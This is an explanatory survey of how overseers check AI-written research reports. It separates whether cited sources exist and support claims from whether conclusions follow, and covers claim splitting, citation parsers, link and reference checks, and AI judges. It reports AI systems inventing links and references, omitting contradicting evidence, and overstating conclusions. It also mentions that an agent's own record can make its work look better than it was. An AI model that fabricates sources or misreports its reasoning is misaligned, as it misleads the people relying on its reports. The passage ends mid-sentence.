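# Checking the evidence an AI cites separately from the conclusions it draws

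## Evidence, inference and conclusion in an AI's answer

AI systems that answer questions from the web usually cite sources. Their answers can go wrong in two broad ways. The AI may attribute to a source something it does not contain, or it may report every source correctly and still draw a conclusion that does not follow. The overseer, meaning the person, institution or AI system that decides whether to accept the answer, has to compare its statements with the sources to find the first fault and judge its argument to find the second. It is an open question whether the overseers and checking tools now in use catch flawed judgment when the evidence is correct.

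### How a model produces a cited report

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. By itself it can answer only from what it learned in training, so developers give it a search tool. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for its Claude models, Claude first determines from the request whether to search. Anthropic's software then runs the search and returns the results, and this can repeat many times before Claude writes its answer. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while a comparison can take ten or more. Each citation includes a page's web address, its title and up to 150 characters of its text.

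Google describes a similar sequence for its Gemini models, where each citation links a marked passage of the answer to a web address. In Google's sample answer about the 2024 European football championship, the sentence on Spain's 2-1 win over England links to an Al Jazeera page, and the next sentence, on Spain's record fourth title, links to the site of UEFA, which runs the tournament.

A deep research agent does this on a larger scale, searching the web over many steps and writing a long report with citations. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce its work to three actions: searching, fetching a page and stopping. A search returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets. The agent opens the pages that look useful, adds their contents to a pool of evidence, and then writes the report from the question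 and the pool. The models in OpenAI's *Deep research* can draw on hundreds of sources and take tens of minutes over a task. Some systems divide the work among several agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a lead agent that plans, sub-agents that search in parallel, and a separate sub-agent for the citations.

Developers present citations as a way to check an AI's answer. In *Introducing deep research*, OpenAI promised output that is "easy to reference and verify". How much a reader can verify by following citations depends on which part of the answer they are checking, so the parts need names.

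### Claims, citations and support

A claim is a single statement in an answer that can be true or false. A citation links a claim to a source offered to support it. Anthropic's *Citations* describes one citation format for answers about documents the user supplies. Software splits each document into sentences, and the answer comes back in blocks, each of which can contain a claim and a list of passages cited for it. The software copies the quoted words from the document, so the quotation is genuine, but the model chooses the passage and can choose one that doesn't fully support the claim.

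A source supports a claim when the source alone is enough to establish it. Researchers often call this relation attribution, but usage varies. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) reviewed 134 papers and found authors using "cite", "attribute" and "quote" for closely related aims.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives an influential test for whether a passage P supports a statement s. P supports s if an ordinary reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". The reader must first fill in whatever the context supplies. Nobody can check "He was 25 years old" against a source without knowing who he was and at what point in his life, so the test applies to a fuller version, such as "George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out".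 The test doesn't assess whether P is right, so a bad source can fully support a false statement. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of sources to other measures.

Support is close to entailment, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another text true. "The trial enrolled only patients aged 18 to 60" entails "The trial enrolled nobody aged 75". The reverse does not hold, since a trial with no 75-year-olds may still have enrolled people of 65. A natural language inference model is software that predicts entailment, usually in the looser sense that a typical reader of one text would take the other to be very likely true. Much automatic citation checking consists of giving such a model the source and the claim and recording its prediction.

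### Four questions for one report

The following example is invented, including the drugs, the papers and all the numbers. A doctor asks a deep research agent which of two drugs does more to keep patients with a certain infection out of hospital. The agent's report contains three statements:

- In a trial of patients aged 18 to 60, 120 of 1,000 patients on drug B went to hospital, against 150 of 1,000 on drug A. (The citation points to the paper on the trial.)
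- The usual dose of drug B is one tablet twice a day. (The citation points to a different paper, a dosage study.)
- Doctors should prefer drug B to drug A for all adults. (There is no citation.)

The statements about the trial and the dose are evidence steps because each adds a fact that a checker can compare with a source. The recommendation is an inference step, since it is meant to follow from earlier steps. It is also the report's conclusion, which is the claim or recommendation that an answer draws from its evidence.

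Besides the dose, the dosage study includes the results of a trial in patients over 60, in which 200 of 1,000 patients on drug A and 200 of 1,000 on drug B went to hospital. These results are not in the report.

An overseer can put four questions to the report:

1. Does each source exist?
2. Does it support the statement that cites it?
3. What do the cited sources contain that is missing from the report?
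4. Does the conclusion follow?

Both papers exist and contain the evidence the report cites. The trial paper gives the same ages and figures as the report, and the dosage study gives the dose.

It fails because it leaves out the trial in over-60s, which is the only evidence about older patients in either paper and appears in a document the agent had already used. Yu and colleagues call this kind of error "contradiction neglect and sourcing bias", in which an agent overlooks conflicting sources or relies too heavily on one of them.

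The conclusion does not follow either. In patients aged 18 to 60, 12% went to hospital on drug B and 15% on drug A. But "all adults" includes people over 60, who were not in that trial, and their rate was 20% on both drugs. Pooling the trials would hide this difference between the age groups. The totals, 320 of 2,000 on drug B against 350 of 2,000 on drug A, look like a benefit for adults in general, but the whole difference of 30 patients comes from the younger group. The equal result in older patients does not prove that drug B has no advantage after 60, since with 1,000 patients on each drug, chance alone could shift the difference by about three and a half percentage points either way. The two papers justify preferring drug B only up to the age of 60 and treating the choice as open for older patients.

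The omission and the bad inference are separate faults, even though they concern the same patients. If the dosage study had contained nothing about over-60s, the agent would still have had no basis for extending a result from "18 to 60" to "all adults". If the agent had reported both trials in full and recommended drug B to everyone anyway, it would have omitted nothing, but its conclusion would still not have followed from the evidence.

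A reader who asks all four questions takes the findings of the cited papers as given. The answers do not show whether the researchers ran the trials well, or whether there is a third trial that the agent never cited.

### Why an overseer would want the checks apart

A checker that looks only at citations would find no errors in the drug report, because both of its citations are accurate. A reader who gives one overall verdict might sense a problem without being able to locate it.

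The checks also require different people and different materials. A short program can check whether the papers exist. A careful reader with no medical training can match the figures to those in the papers. Finding the trial in over-60s takes someone who keeps reading the dosage study after finding the dose. Judging whether results in younger patients carry over to older ones takes someone who knows clinical trials.

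In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) had people check AI answers step by step. To compare a step with a source, annotators had to read one paragraph closely and ignore everything else. To judge an inference, they had to look over the whole argument for gaps and draw on background knowledge. The researchers observed that these two ways of thinking can interfere with each other, so they made them separate tasks that different annotators could do independently.

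Annotators who judged the inferences had to assume that every stated fact was true. In one example, the stated facts are that Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, and the inference is that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference follows from the stated figures. A single mark for "correctness" would not distinguish this error from the one in the drug report, which draws a wrong inference from accurate figures.

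Step-by-step checking also shows which part of an argument needs fixing. The drug report needs a new recommendation and a sentence on the over-60s, but its existing citations can stay. An answer with the Texas error needs a better source and a new comparison. Designers of tests for deep research agents have begun to separate scores in a similar way. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, describes DeepResearch Bench, a test that scores a report's quality separately from the accuracy of its citations. The survey warns that a report can score well on quality even when some of its citations can't be verified.

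### Where the line blurs

The separation is less clean than the four numbered questions suggest, because deciding what a source supports already takes some inference. For example, the passage that Rashkin and colleagues use gives Harrison's date of birth, February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, but the reader has to work out his age at the album's release from the two dates. In another of their examples, a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. To accept the claim, a reader must add the numbers, know that these three films make up the trilogy, and assume that every figure refers to the cinema version.

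Such cases are common enough to matter. Jacovi and colleagues rechecked 40 steps that their annotators had marked as unsupported. Thirteen were true and came with relevant evidence, but verifying them required further reasoning or outside knowledge, such as which teams play in Spain's La Liga.

The wording of an answer can also determine which check catches an error. If the agent had cited the trial for its recommendation, writing "According to the trial, doctors should prefer drug B for all adults," the statement would be plainly wrong, and the support check would catch an error that it let through before. If the agent had instead left the patients' ages out of its sentence about the trial, a person checking support would have to look ahead to the conclusion. Rashkin and colleagues instruct annotators to mark a statement as "not fully attributable" when important context is missing, but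 whether the ages are important depends on what the report goes on to recommend. An overseer who runs only one of the checks may therefore miss an error because of where the agent put its citations and qualifications.

### AI judges and how to score a checker

People cannot read every source behind every AI report, so software does much of the checking. Besides natural language inference models, evaluators use AI judges, which are language models that grade or check another model's output. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) says that a judge typically works from criteria or a rubric covering properties such as correctness and relevance. The judges also need checking, but *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) notes that evaluators rarely measure the judges' reliability systematically or report it with their results.

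Researchers score a checker by comparing its verdicts with verdicts they already trust. Suppose a set of 100 claims contains 80 that their sources support and 20 that they do not. A checker flags 10 claims as unsupported, and 8 of those flags are right. Precision is the share of the flags that are right, 8 out of 10, or 0.8. Recall is the share of the unsupported claims that the checker caught, 8 out of 20, or 0.4. F1 combines the two:

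F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.53

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, so a checker cannot score well by flagging everything or by flagging only the claim it is surest of.

Accuracy alone would overstate how well this checker performs. It labels 86 claims in 100 correctly, but a program that labels every claim "supported" would get 80 right. Macro-F1 reduces this problem by calculating F1 for each class separately and taking the plain average. The checker scores 0.53 on unsupported claims and 0.92 on supported ones, for a macro-F1 of about 0.73. The program that labels everything "supported" scores 0 and 0.89, for about 0.44.

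Precision and recall can also apply to an answer's citations. Schreieder and colleagues describe metrics that compare the sources an AI cited with a list of the sources it should have cited. Precision is the share of its citations that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that it cited.

In one task, Jacovi and colleagues had four language models sort steps into evidence steps, inference steps and steps that are both. Separate checking relies on this distinction. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, did best, with a macro-F1 of 64.1 out of 100. The researchers reported macro-F1 because the classes in their data were uneven.

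## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

Most fact-checking software begins by turning an answer into a list of claims, and it checks only what is on that list. It splits the text into sentences or smaller pieces, rewrites each piece so that it makes sense alone, drops any that no source could confirm or refute, and matches the rest to sources.

### From a paragraph to a list

An answer is easiest to split into sentences, but many sentences mix true and false information. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports that biographies written by ChatGPT averaged 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and that 40% of the sentences combined supported pieces with unsupported ones. Many later tools have a language model split each sentence into atomic claims, which carry one piece of information each. How finely to split a sentence is a choice. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal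 and Durrett, 2024) points out that "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986" could stay whole or become three claims, about the medal, the venue and the date.

Splitting an answer also removes context needed to check some claims, such as who "he" is in "He was 25 years old." Rewriting a claim so that it stands alone is called decontextualisation, and it is hard to know how much context to restore. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, suggest judging a rewritten claim by whether the context it still lacks changes the fact-checker's verdict. For example, if a claim about a politician's support for regulation in one field doesn't name the field, evidence that he opposed regulation in another can make it look false.

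The next step is to decide which claims are checkable. Some tools keep only statements that evidence could verify and drop opinions and advice. That makes sense for a phrase like "a rich legacy", but the advice in a report may be the part its reader acts on. A filter that treats "Doctors should prefer drug B to drug A for all adults" as advice removes the conclusion of the drug report from the check. (SmoothScore, a later measure, extracts conclusions on purpose.)

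### FActScore and its successors

Much of this work goes back to FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023. For one answer, the score is a simple share:

FActScore = atomic claims that the knowledge source supports ÷ all atomic claims in the answer

A model's FActScore is the average score of the answers it gives, excluding refusals. The evaluator chooses the knowledge source, which was Wikipedia in the original tests, so the score does not depend on the answer's own citations.

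With its two papers as the knowledge source, the invented drug report might yield five claims:

1. A trial compared drugs A and B in patients aged 18 to 60.
2. In the trial, 120 of 1,000 patients on drug B went to hospital.
3. In the trial, 150 of 1,000 patients on drug A went to hospital.
4. The usual dose of drug B is one tablet twice a day.
5. Doctors should prefer drug B to drug A for all adults.

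The papers support the first four claims, so the score is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. If a filter drops the recommendation, the score for the same report rises to 4 ÷ 4 = 1. If the software instead splits the first claim into two, one about the comparison and one about the patients' ages, the same report scores 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, every claim matters equally, and the source does not conflict with or repeat itself. They tested it on biographies because those fit the assumptions reasonably well. The drug report fits them badly because its recommendation matters more than the dose, but the formula gives both the same weight. The formula also measures only precision, so an answer with a few safe claims can score 1, and leaving out the trial in over-60s does not lower the drug report's score.

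Later tools changed most parts of this design, and *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) describes several of these tools. SAFE (2024) rewrites claims to replace pronouns with what they refer to, and sets a target number of facts so that a very short answer no longer gets full marks. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims and keeps details such as time and place attached to them, but one wrong detail then makes the whole claim fail.

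TriQua, published in August 2026, is meant to avoid that by separating a core fact from its qualifiers. It splits "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" into a core fact about the population and two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion. If only the year is wrong, the sentence still scores 2 out of 3. On 157 biographies that people had already scored, TriQua's scores were slightly closer to the human scores than VeriScore's were. With the largest Qwen model tested, TriQua's average error was 0.082, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore.

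In the same paper, models given short claims and the relevant evidence did best overall when they judged each claim whole instead of splitting it. With one model, the F1 score was 87.6 for whole claims and 83.5 for TriQua, and with a larger model the gap was only 0.3 points. TriQua was too strict, because one rejected piece was enough to reject the entire claim. Splitting is more useful for a long answer, where the overseer needs to know which part is wrong.

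### How cutting and rewriting change the score

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, ran six splitting methods on the same biographies, which 12 language models had written about 500 people. The methods produced between 20.0 and 42.3 valid pieces per biography, where a valid piece is one that the original sentence supports. The FActScore of the same text changed with the splitting method. Some pieces were nonsense. For example, a method based on grammatical analysis turned a mention of "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil", which a check against Wikipedia would probably not support. The researchers recommend discarding any piece that its own sentence does not support, so that splitting errors do not count against the model that wrote the text.

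Rewriting can change the score even more. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) again left the biographies unchanged. The average score was 33.0% when the text was only split and 46.0% when each piece was also rewritten to stand alone. It reached 61.5% when the sentences were rewritten first and then split, and the checker was given the full rewritten sentence as context. In a comparison of matched claims, rewriting changed 16% of the verdicts from false to true and 3% from true to false. Nearly half of the changes to "true" involved replacing a pronoun, so the checker had probably marked many of these claims false because it could not identify who "she" was.

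However, rewriting before splitting can raise a score without making it more accurate, because it can produce the same easy claim several times, such as "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker", and each copy adds to the score. Rewriting can also introduce errors. The claim "He began his wrestling career" was true of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, but the rewritten version added another wrestler's name as his alias, and the checker rejected it. To address this, DnDScore gives the checker both versions, the short one to judge and the long one as context.

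Occasional errors within one method seem to matter less than the choice of method. For *VetScore* (2026), which covers cited answers to veterinary questions, researchers checked 120 segments by hand and found problems in 11, most of them minor. Correcting these changed scores by an average of 0.07 in the affected segments and 0.006 across the whole sample.

### Tying claims to citations

Software that checks an answer's own citations must also work out which statement each citation belongs to. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) describes a parser that does this with fixed rules instead of a language model, so the same report always gives the same result. The parser reads reports in Markdown, a plain-text format that uses punctuation to mark headings and links. It tidies the spacing, removes blocks of computer code that might contain false matches, and builds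 a tree of the document's parts. It collects the citations from the tree, whether they are numbers, footnotes, links or bare web addresses, and lists each address once. It then splits the text into sentences and pairs each sentence with its citations.

Writers often put one citation at the end of several sentences that share a source. The parser therefore assumes that a citation at the end of a passage also applies to the uncited sentences before it. This assumption will often be right, but it can go wrong in several ways.

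In the drug report, the recommendation comes last and has no citation in or after it, so the rule assigns it none and it is never checked. If the agent had put the recommendation directly before the sentence on the trial, the rule would have attached the trial paper to both sentences. The checker would then have recorded a bad citation for the recommendation, even though the agent cited nothing for it.

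The rule also fails when a writer names a source before making claims about it. For example, a passage might open with a link to the dosage study, continue with an uncited sentence about that study's patients, and end with a link to a price list. The parser would assign the middle sentence to the price list, so the sentence would fail the check even if it were accurate.

When a sentence has two citations, the framework compares the whole sentence with each source in turn. A sentence that correctly takes the hospital figures from one paper and the dose from another could fail both comparisons, because each paper contains only part of the information.

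Onweller and colleagues do not report how often the parser mismatches sentences and sources. Their main result is that 39% to 77% of the leading models' citations passed a factual check, but parser errors may have caused some of the failures.

### What splitting loses

Words such as "because", "therefore" and "overall" connect claims. A checker that scores claims one by one can approve the claims on both sides of such a word without testing the connection between them.

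Suppose the drug report had included the sentence "Fewer patients went to hospital on drug B because they took it twice a day." A splitter could produce two claims, that fewer patients went to hospital on drug B and that patients take it twice a day. The trial paper supports the first and the dosage study supports the second. The sentence therefore scores 2 out of 2, even though neither paper includes the claim that twice-daily dosing caused the difference.

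"Therefore" disappears in the same way. Suppose a trial included only patients under 61, and an answer says "Drug B did better in the trial, therefore doctors should prefer it for all adults". The splitter separates this into a result and a recommendation, and the checker looks for a source that contains the recommendation. If it finds a guideline that does, the claim passes, even though nobody has checked whether the trial justifies it. If it finds nothing, it marks the claim "unsupported", which doesn't show that the mistake was applying the result to older patients.

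"Overall, the evidence favours drug B" is still a single claim after splitting, but it is about all the evidence. A checker that compares it with the trial paper alone will find that the paper is consistent with it.

*VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information is lost when SAFE splits an answer into claims. Four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from AI answers and judged 12.7% of them incomplete. About half of the incomplete claims had lost a condition. For example, one claim was that the price of gold could drop by 20% to 50% or more, but the original answer had said this could happen if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. The annotators also found that an average of 1.24 links of time, cause or condition were missing per answer, compared with an average of 24.5 extracted claims. That is a small number, but an argument may depend on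 one of the missing links.

VeriFact uses three language models to find such gaps, then restores the lost conditions and adds each missing link as a separate claim. This cut the number of missing links by 37%. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a model instead lists the causes, comparisons and conditions in a sentence before splitting it. Either method could turn the "because" in the drug example into a claim that a checker would reject. Both help less with the recommendation, because the agent itself made the step from "18 to 60" to "all adults", so the checker has to judge the reasoning rather than just look it up.

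The order of statements also affects their meaning. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) rearranged true statements into misleading stories, and FActScore did no better than chance at distinguishing these from accurate ones.

### Recording the links while writing

An overseer could ask the agent to keep a record of its argument, so that no one has to reconstruct it from the finished text. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues proposed this in *From Fluent to Verifiable* (February 2026). Their agent would build a graph whose nodes are sources, reasoning steps and claims. Each link would have a label, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and each supporting link would also have a strength from 0 to 1. A reviewer of the drug report could start at the recommendation and trace it back to a reasoning step that reads "The result in patients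 aged 18 to 60 holds for all adults."

The paper defines four measures for such a record:

- **Provenance coverage** is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- **Provenance soundness** is the share of citations whose source entails the claim strongly enough.
- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports.
- **Audit effort** is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

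As written, the drug report has a coverage of 2 out of 3, because nothing connects the recommendation to a source. If the agent recorded its faulty reasoning step, coverage would rise to 3 out of 3, and soundness would stay perfect because both citations are accurate. Contradiction transparency might not show a problem either, since the drug can help younger patients without helping older ones. The record would make the faulty step easy to find, but someone would still have to judge it. The proposal is also untested, and its only demonstration is an illustrative example in which coverage rises from 0.33 to 1.

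Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a working system for a narrower task. In *VeriGraph*, they trained an agent that analyses tables of data by writing code and records evidence and inference with separate commands. The evidence command attaches a plain-language claim to a value that the code has computed, and the software accepts the claim only if that value exists. The inference command records a conclusion with its premises and the reason for drawing it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could still describe a real value misleadingly, but a reviewer would know which link to inspect. When they split the agent's answers into atomic claims, its records supported 87.6% of them, compared with 78.5% for the best of the other agents. They tested the system on data analysis, where code computes the evidence, and not on reports that cite web pages.

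An agent that records its own work may make that work look better than it was. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) therefore builds the graph from the session log, which includes the commands the agent ran and the files it changed. The paper demonstrates the system on a data analysis task and a coding task. Software copies the log by fixed rules, so a reviewer can rely on it for what the agent did. A second AI then decides which entries belong together and which of them support the final claim, so those links are its interpretation.

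## Checking that the source exists and supports the statement

Once software has paired each claim with its citation, an overseer can check whether the source exists and then whether it supports the claim. Programs do the first check with little effort and miss little. The second requires reading the source, and the AI systems that now do most of this reading make enough mistakes to distort the scores they produce.

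### Testing links

A program tests a link by requesting the page and reading the status code the server returns. Code 200 means the page loaded, and 404 means the server has no such page. Code 403 means the server refused the request, often because it blocks automated visitors, so it is weak evidence that the page is missing.

A dead link may once have worked, or it may have been invented. To tell which, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of past web pages, in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). They classed a link as stale if the archive had a copy from any date, and as invented if it had none.

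They applied this test to links from ten models and research agents that had answered 100 research questions. Between 5% and 18% of each system's links were dead, and between 3% and 13% were both dead and missing from the archive. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent had the highest rates, at 18.5% and 13.3%. OpenAI's research agent had 10.1% and 3.5%, so most of its dead links had once led to real pages. Every dead link from four other OpenAI models was missing from the archive, which suggests that these models had made up the addresses instead of retrieving them.

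Together, the two research agents invented 10.7% of their links by this measure, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that ran simpler searches. But Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links, so the combined figure mostly reflects that agent's results.

Rao and colleagues also gave three models questions written by experts in 32 fields, and 8.2% of the 168,021 links in the answers were dead. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

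The archive is incomplete, so a real page that it never copied counts as invented once it goes offline. The researchers still regard their rates as conservative, partly because they did not count blocked pages as dead. That choice can't offset much of the overcount, since 99.7% of the blocked pages in a separate check were live. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

The same team released urlhealth, an 83-line program that sorts links into live, dead, probably invented and unknown. Three models answered 435 questions and could use the program to check their links and replace any that failed. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that had already failed, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were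 still not live.

These final rates leave out the unknown links, which made up 10% to 20% of the total. When the researchers opened 600 of those links in a real browser, 11% were dead, so the true rates may be one or two percentage points higher. The researchers also measured only whether the replacement pages loaded. A model can pass the urlhealth check with any live page, including one unrelated to the claim.

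### Looking up titles and identifiers

If a reference to a paper has no link, a program can search a catalogue for the title or look up an identifier such as a DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for each article. The program also has to compare the registered details with the reference, because a real DOI can appear next to an invented title.

In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), simple text matching settled 94.1% of the bibliographic details without an AI judge. The rest included cases where a paper had one DOI for the preprint and another for the published version. The AI judge tended to mark these pairs as wrong, while the human checker recognised them as two versions of the same work.

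The largest study of this kind, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, covers 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted the title of each reference and found close matches for 95.1% of them in an index built from two large catalogues. They then used a language model to remove items that were not academic works and repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A Google Scholar search found some of the rest.

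Some unmatched references are real works that the catalogues lack, so Zhao and colleagues did not label individual references as invented. They measured the unmatched rate before language models came into wide use and treated the later increase as the invented share. By August 2025, that share was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN, three sites where researchers post papers before journals publish them. It was 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

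Most of the increase came from papers with only a small share of unmatched references, which makes the problem hard to spot by eye. The researchers estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references get past arXiv's moderators. They also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Scientific references can be checked against good catalogues, but invented references have also appeared in court filings and consultancy reports, which often cite material that no single catalogue covers.

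A title search doesn't catch a reference that has a real title but the wrong authors. Invented references are also entering the databases that these searches rely on. Google Scholar, for example, lists a growing number of nonexistent works because other papers cite them. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference if several papers had cited the same title, so an invented title could pass once enough authors had copied it.

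Agreement between models is another sign that a citation is accurate. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined 69,557 citations from ten models and found that 95.6% of those produced by three or more models were accurate. Agreement helps less with obscure works, which few models are likely to name.

### Applying the attribution standard

Once a checker has the source, it can apply Rashkin and colleagues' test, which asks whether a human reader would agree that "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. They named this standard Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), and much citation-checking software tries to predict the reader's verdict.

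The software fetches the page, extracts its text, chooses how much to use and compares that portion with the claim. A natural language inference model estimates how likely the text is to entail the claim, and its developer sets the threshold above which the claim counts as supported. An AI judge receives the text, the claim and written instructions, and returns a verdict, often with reasons. Its developer can specify in the instructions how to treat borderline cases, such as a claim that is slightly more specific than its source.

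Researchers also use different sets of verdicts. Some use only "supported" and "not supported", some add "partially supported", and others distinguish a claim that the source contradicts from one that it doesn't mention. The last distinction helps show how to repair a claim. If the drug report had put the number of hospital patients on drug B at 100 instead of 120, the trial paper would contradict it, and the agent would need to correct the figure. If the report had cited the trial for a statement that drug B is cheaper, but the paper contained no prices, the statement might be true and need a different source.

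### Citation recall and citation precision

Two measures summarise the verdicts for a whole answer. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) credits them to ALCE, a test that Gao and colleagues published in 2023:

Citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements that need a citation

Citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Suppose an answer makes 10 statements that need a source and gives 12 citations. Seven statements have one citation each, and each citation supports its statement. An eighth statement has two citations, either of which would be enough. The last two statements have three citations between them, none of which supports its statement. Recall is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8, and precision is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75.

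(Schreieder and colleagues' review uses the same names for comparisons with a list of expected sources. DeepTRACE, an audit of AI search engines, combines similar citation measures with others for one-sided answers.)

A developer can raise precision without improving the answer. Deleting the three bad citations gives a precision of 9 ÷ 9 = 1, but recall stays at 0.8 because two statements still have no support.

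The drug report has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, because its recommendation has no citation. Citing a guideline that makes the same recommendation would raise recall to 1 without improving the argument.

### How accurate the checkers are

These scores are reliable only if the checkers' verdicts are correct. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested the checkers on claims from seven existing datasets, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, so random guessing would score a macro-F1 of about 50 out of 100. After extra training on such examples, GPT-3.5 scored 77.7 on new claims from the datasets used in its training and 81.9 on claims from other datasets. Without extra training, GPT-4 scored 73.3 and 78.9. No checker scored above 62 on answers to questions that specialists had written in their own fields.

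Li and colleagues examined more than 300 of GPT-3.5's errors. In about two-thirds, the model had overlooked a detail such as a number or an event, or had failed to make a simple inference from the source. Another 26.8% arose because the human annotators had seen the whole web page while the model received only an extract. Some of the errors therefore came from how the researchers prepared the text rather than from how the model read it.

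Newer judges are more dependable but still uneven. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) reports how often Claude Opus 4.8 scored a supported claim above an unsupported one, using claims from four of the same datasets. The rate ranged from 0.73 to 0.92 depending on the dataset, compared with 0.5 by chance. Other automatic checkers, including trained inference models, did well on some datasets and no better than chance on others. An overseer therefore can't assume that a checker that scores well on encyclopaedia facts will do as well on medical reports.

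Comparisons with human readers show that AI judges tend to be too lenient. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), an AI judge and 15 researchers assessed the same 80 claims and agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge had passed a claim that the researcher failed. An overseer who rechecked only the claims the judge failed would have missed these, which made up about a quarter of the total. One system's claims were especially hard to interpret, and without them agreement rose to 75%.

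Other judges are too strict. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared several judges with a human annotator on 102 claims and found agreement of 80.4% to 90.2%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

Adding more judges doesn't settle which one is right. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a majority vote only averages the judges' different thresholds, and that researchers need reference labels to show where the threshold belongs. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compares eight AI judges on 624 pairs of claims and sources, but its reference labels for relevance and factual support came from a panel of six AI judges. A high score on such a test shows agreement with other AI systems, which may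 make the same mistakes.

### Working links, relevant pages and missing facts

Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC applied both checks to 14 models in May 2026. They took 130 research questions from two existing tests, had the models use web search to write reports with citations, and retrieved the cited pages. A program tested whether each link worked. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim's facts.

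For the 11 leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but the share of citations that passed the factual check ranged from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% of its pages were on topic, yet only 47.7% supported the claim. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

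The three open models produced a cited report in only 17% to 40% of attempts. Each model may have answered far fewer questions than the total suggests, because published success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are possible with 30 attempts but not with 130.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. The table gives the share of citations that passed the factual check at four of the seven limits.

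| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper's headline drop of about 42% is the average of a 62-percentage-point decline for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point decline for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when combining too many sources. That fits the results, but a model that searches more may also write longer reports and cite different kinds of pages. The paper doesn't report how many citations there were at each limit, so the starting values near 80% may be based on few citations.

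The way the researchers prepared the sources could also have lowered the scores. They gave the relevance judge only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words, and they mention no such limit for the factual check. If the same limit applied there, a claim would fail whenever its evidence came later in the page, because the judge had to count missing facts as unsupported. The opening of a page usually shows its topic but seldom contains all its figures, so this limit would by itself produce high relevance scores and low support scores.

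The judge's own errors matter as well. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand to calibrate it, but they report no rate of agreement. Suppose that it is right with probability *a*, whether or not the source supports the claim, and that a share *p* of a model's citations is sound. The measured score is then

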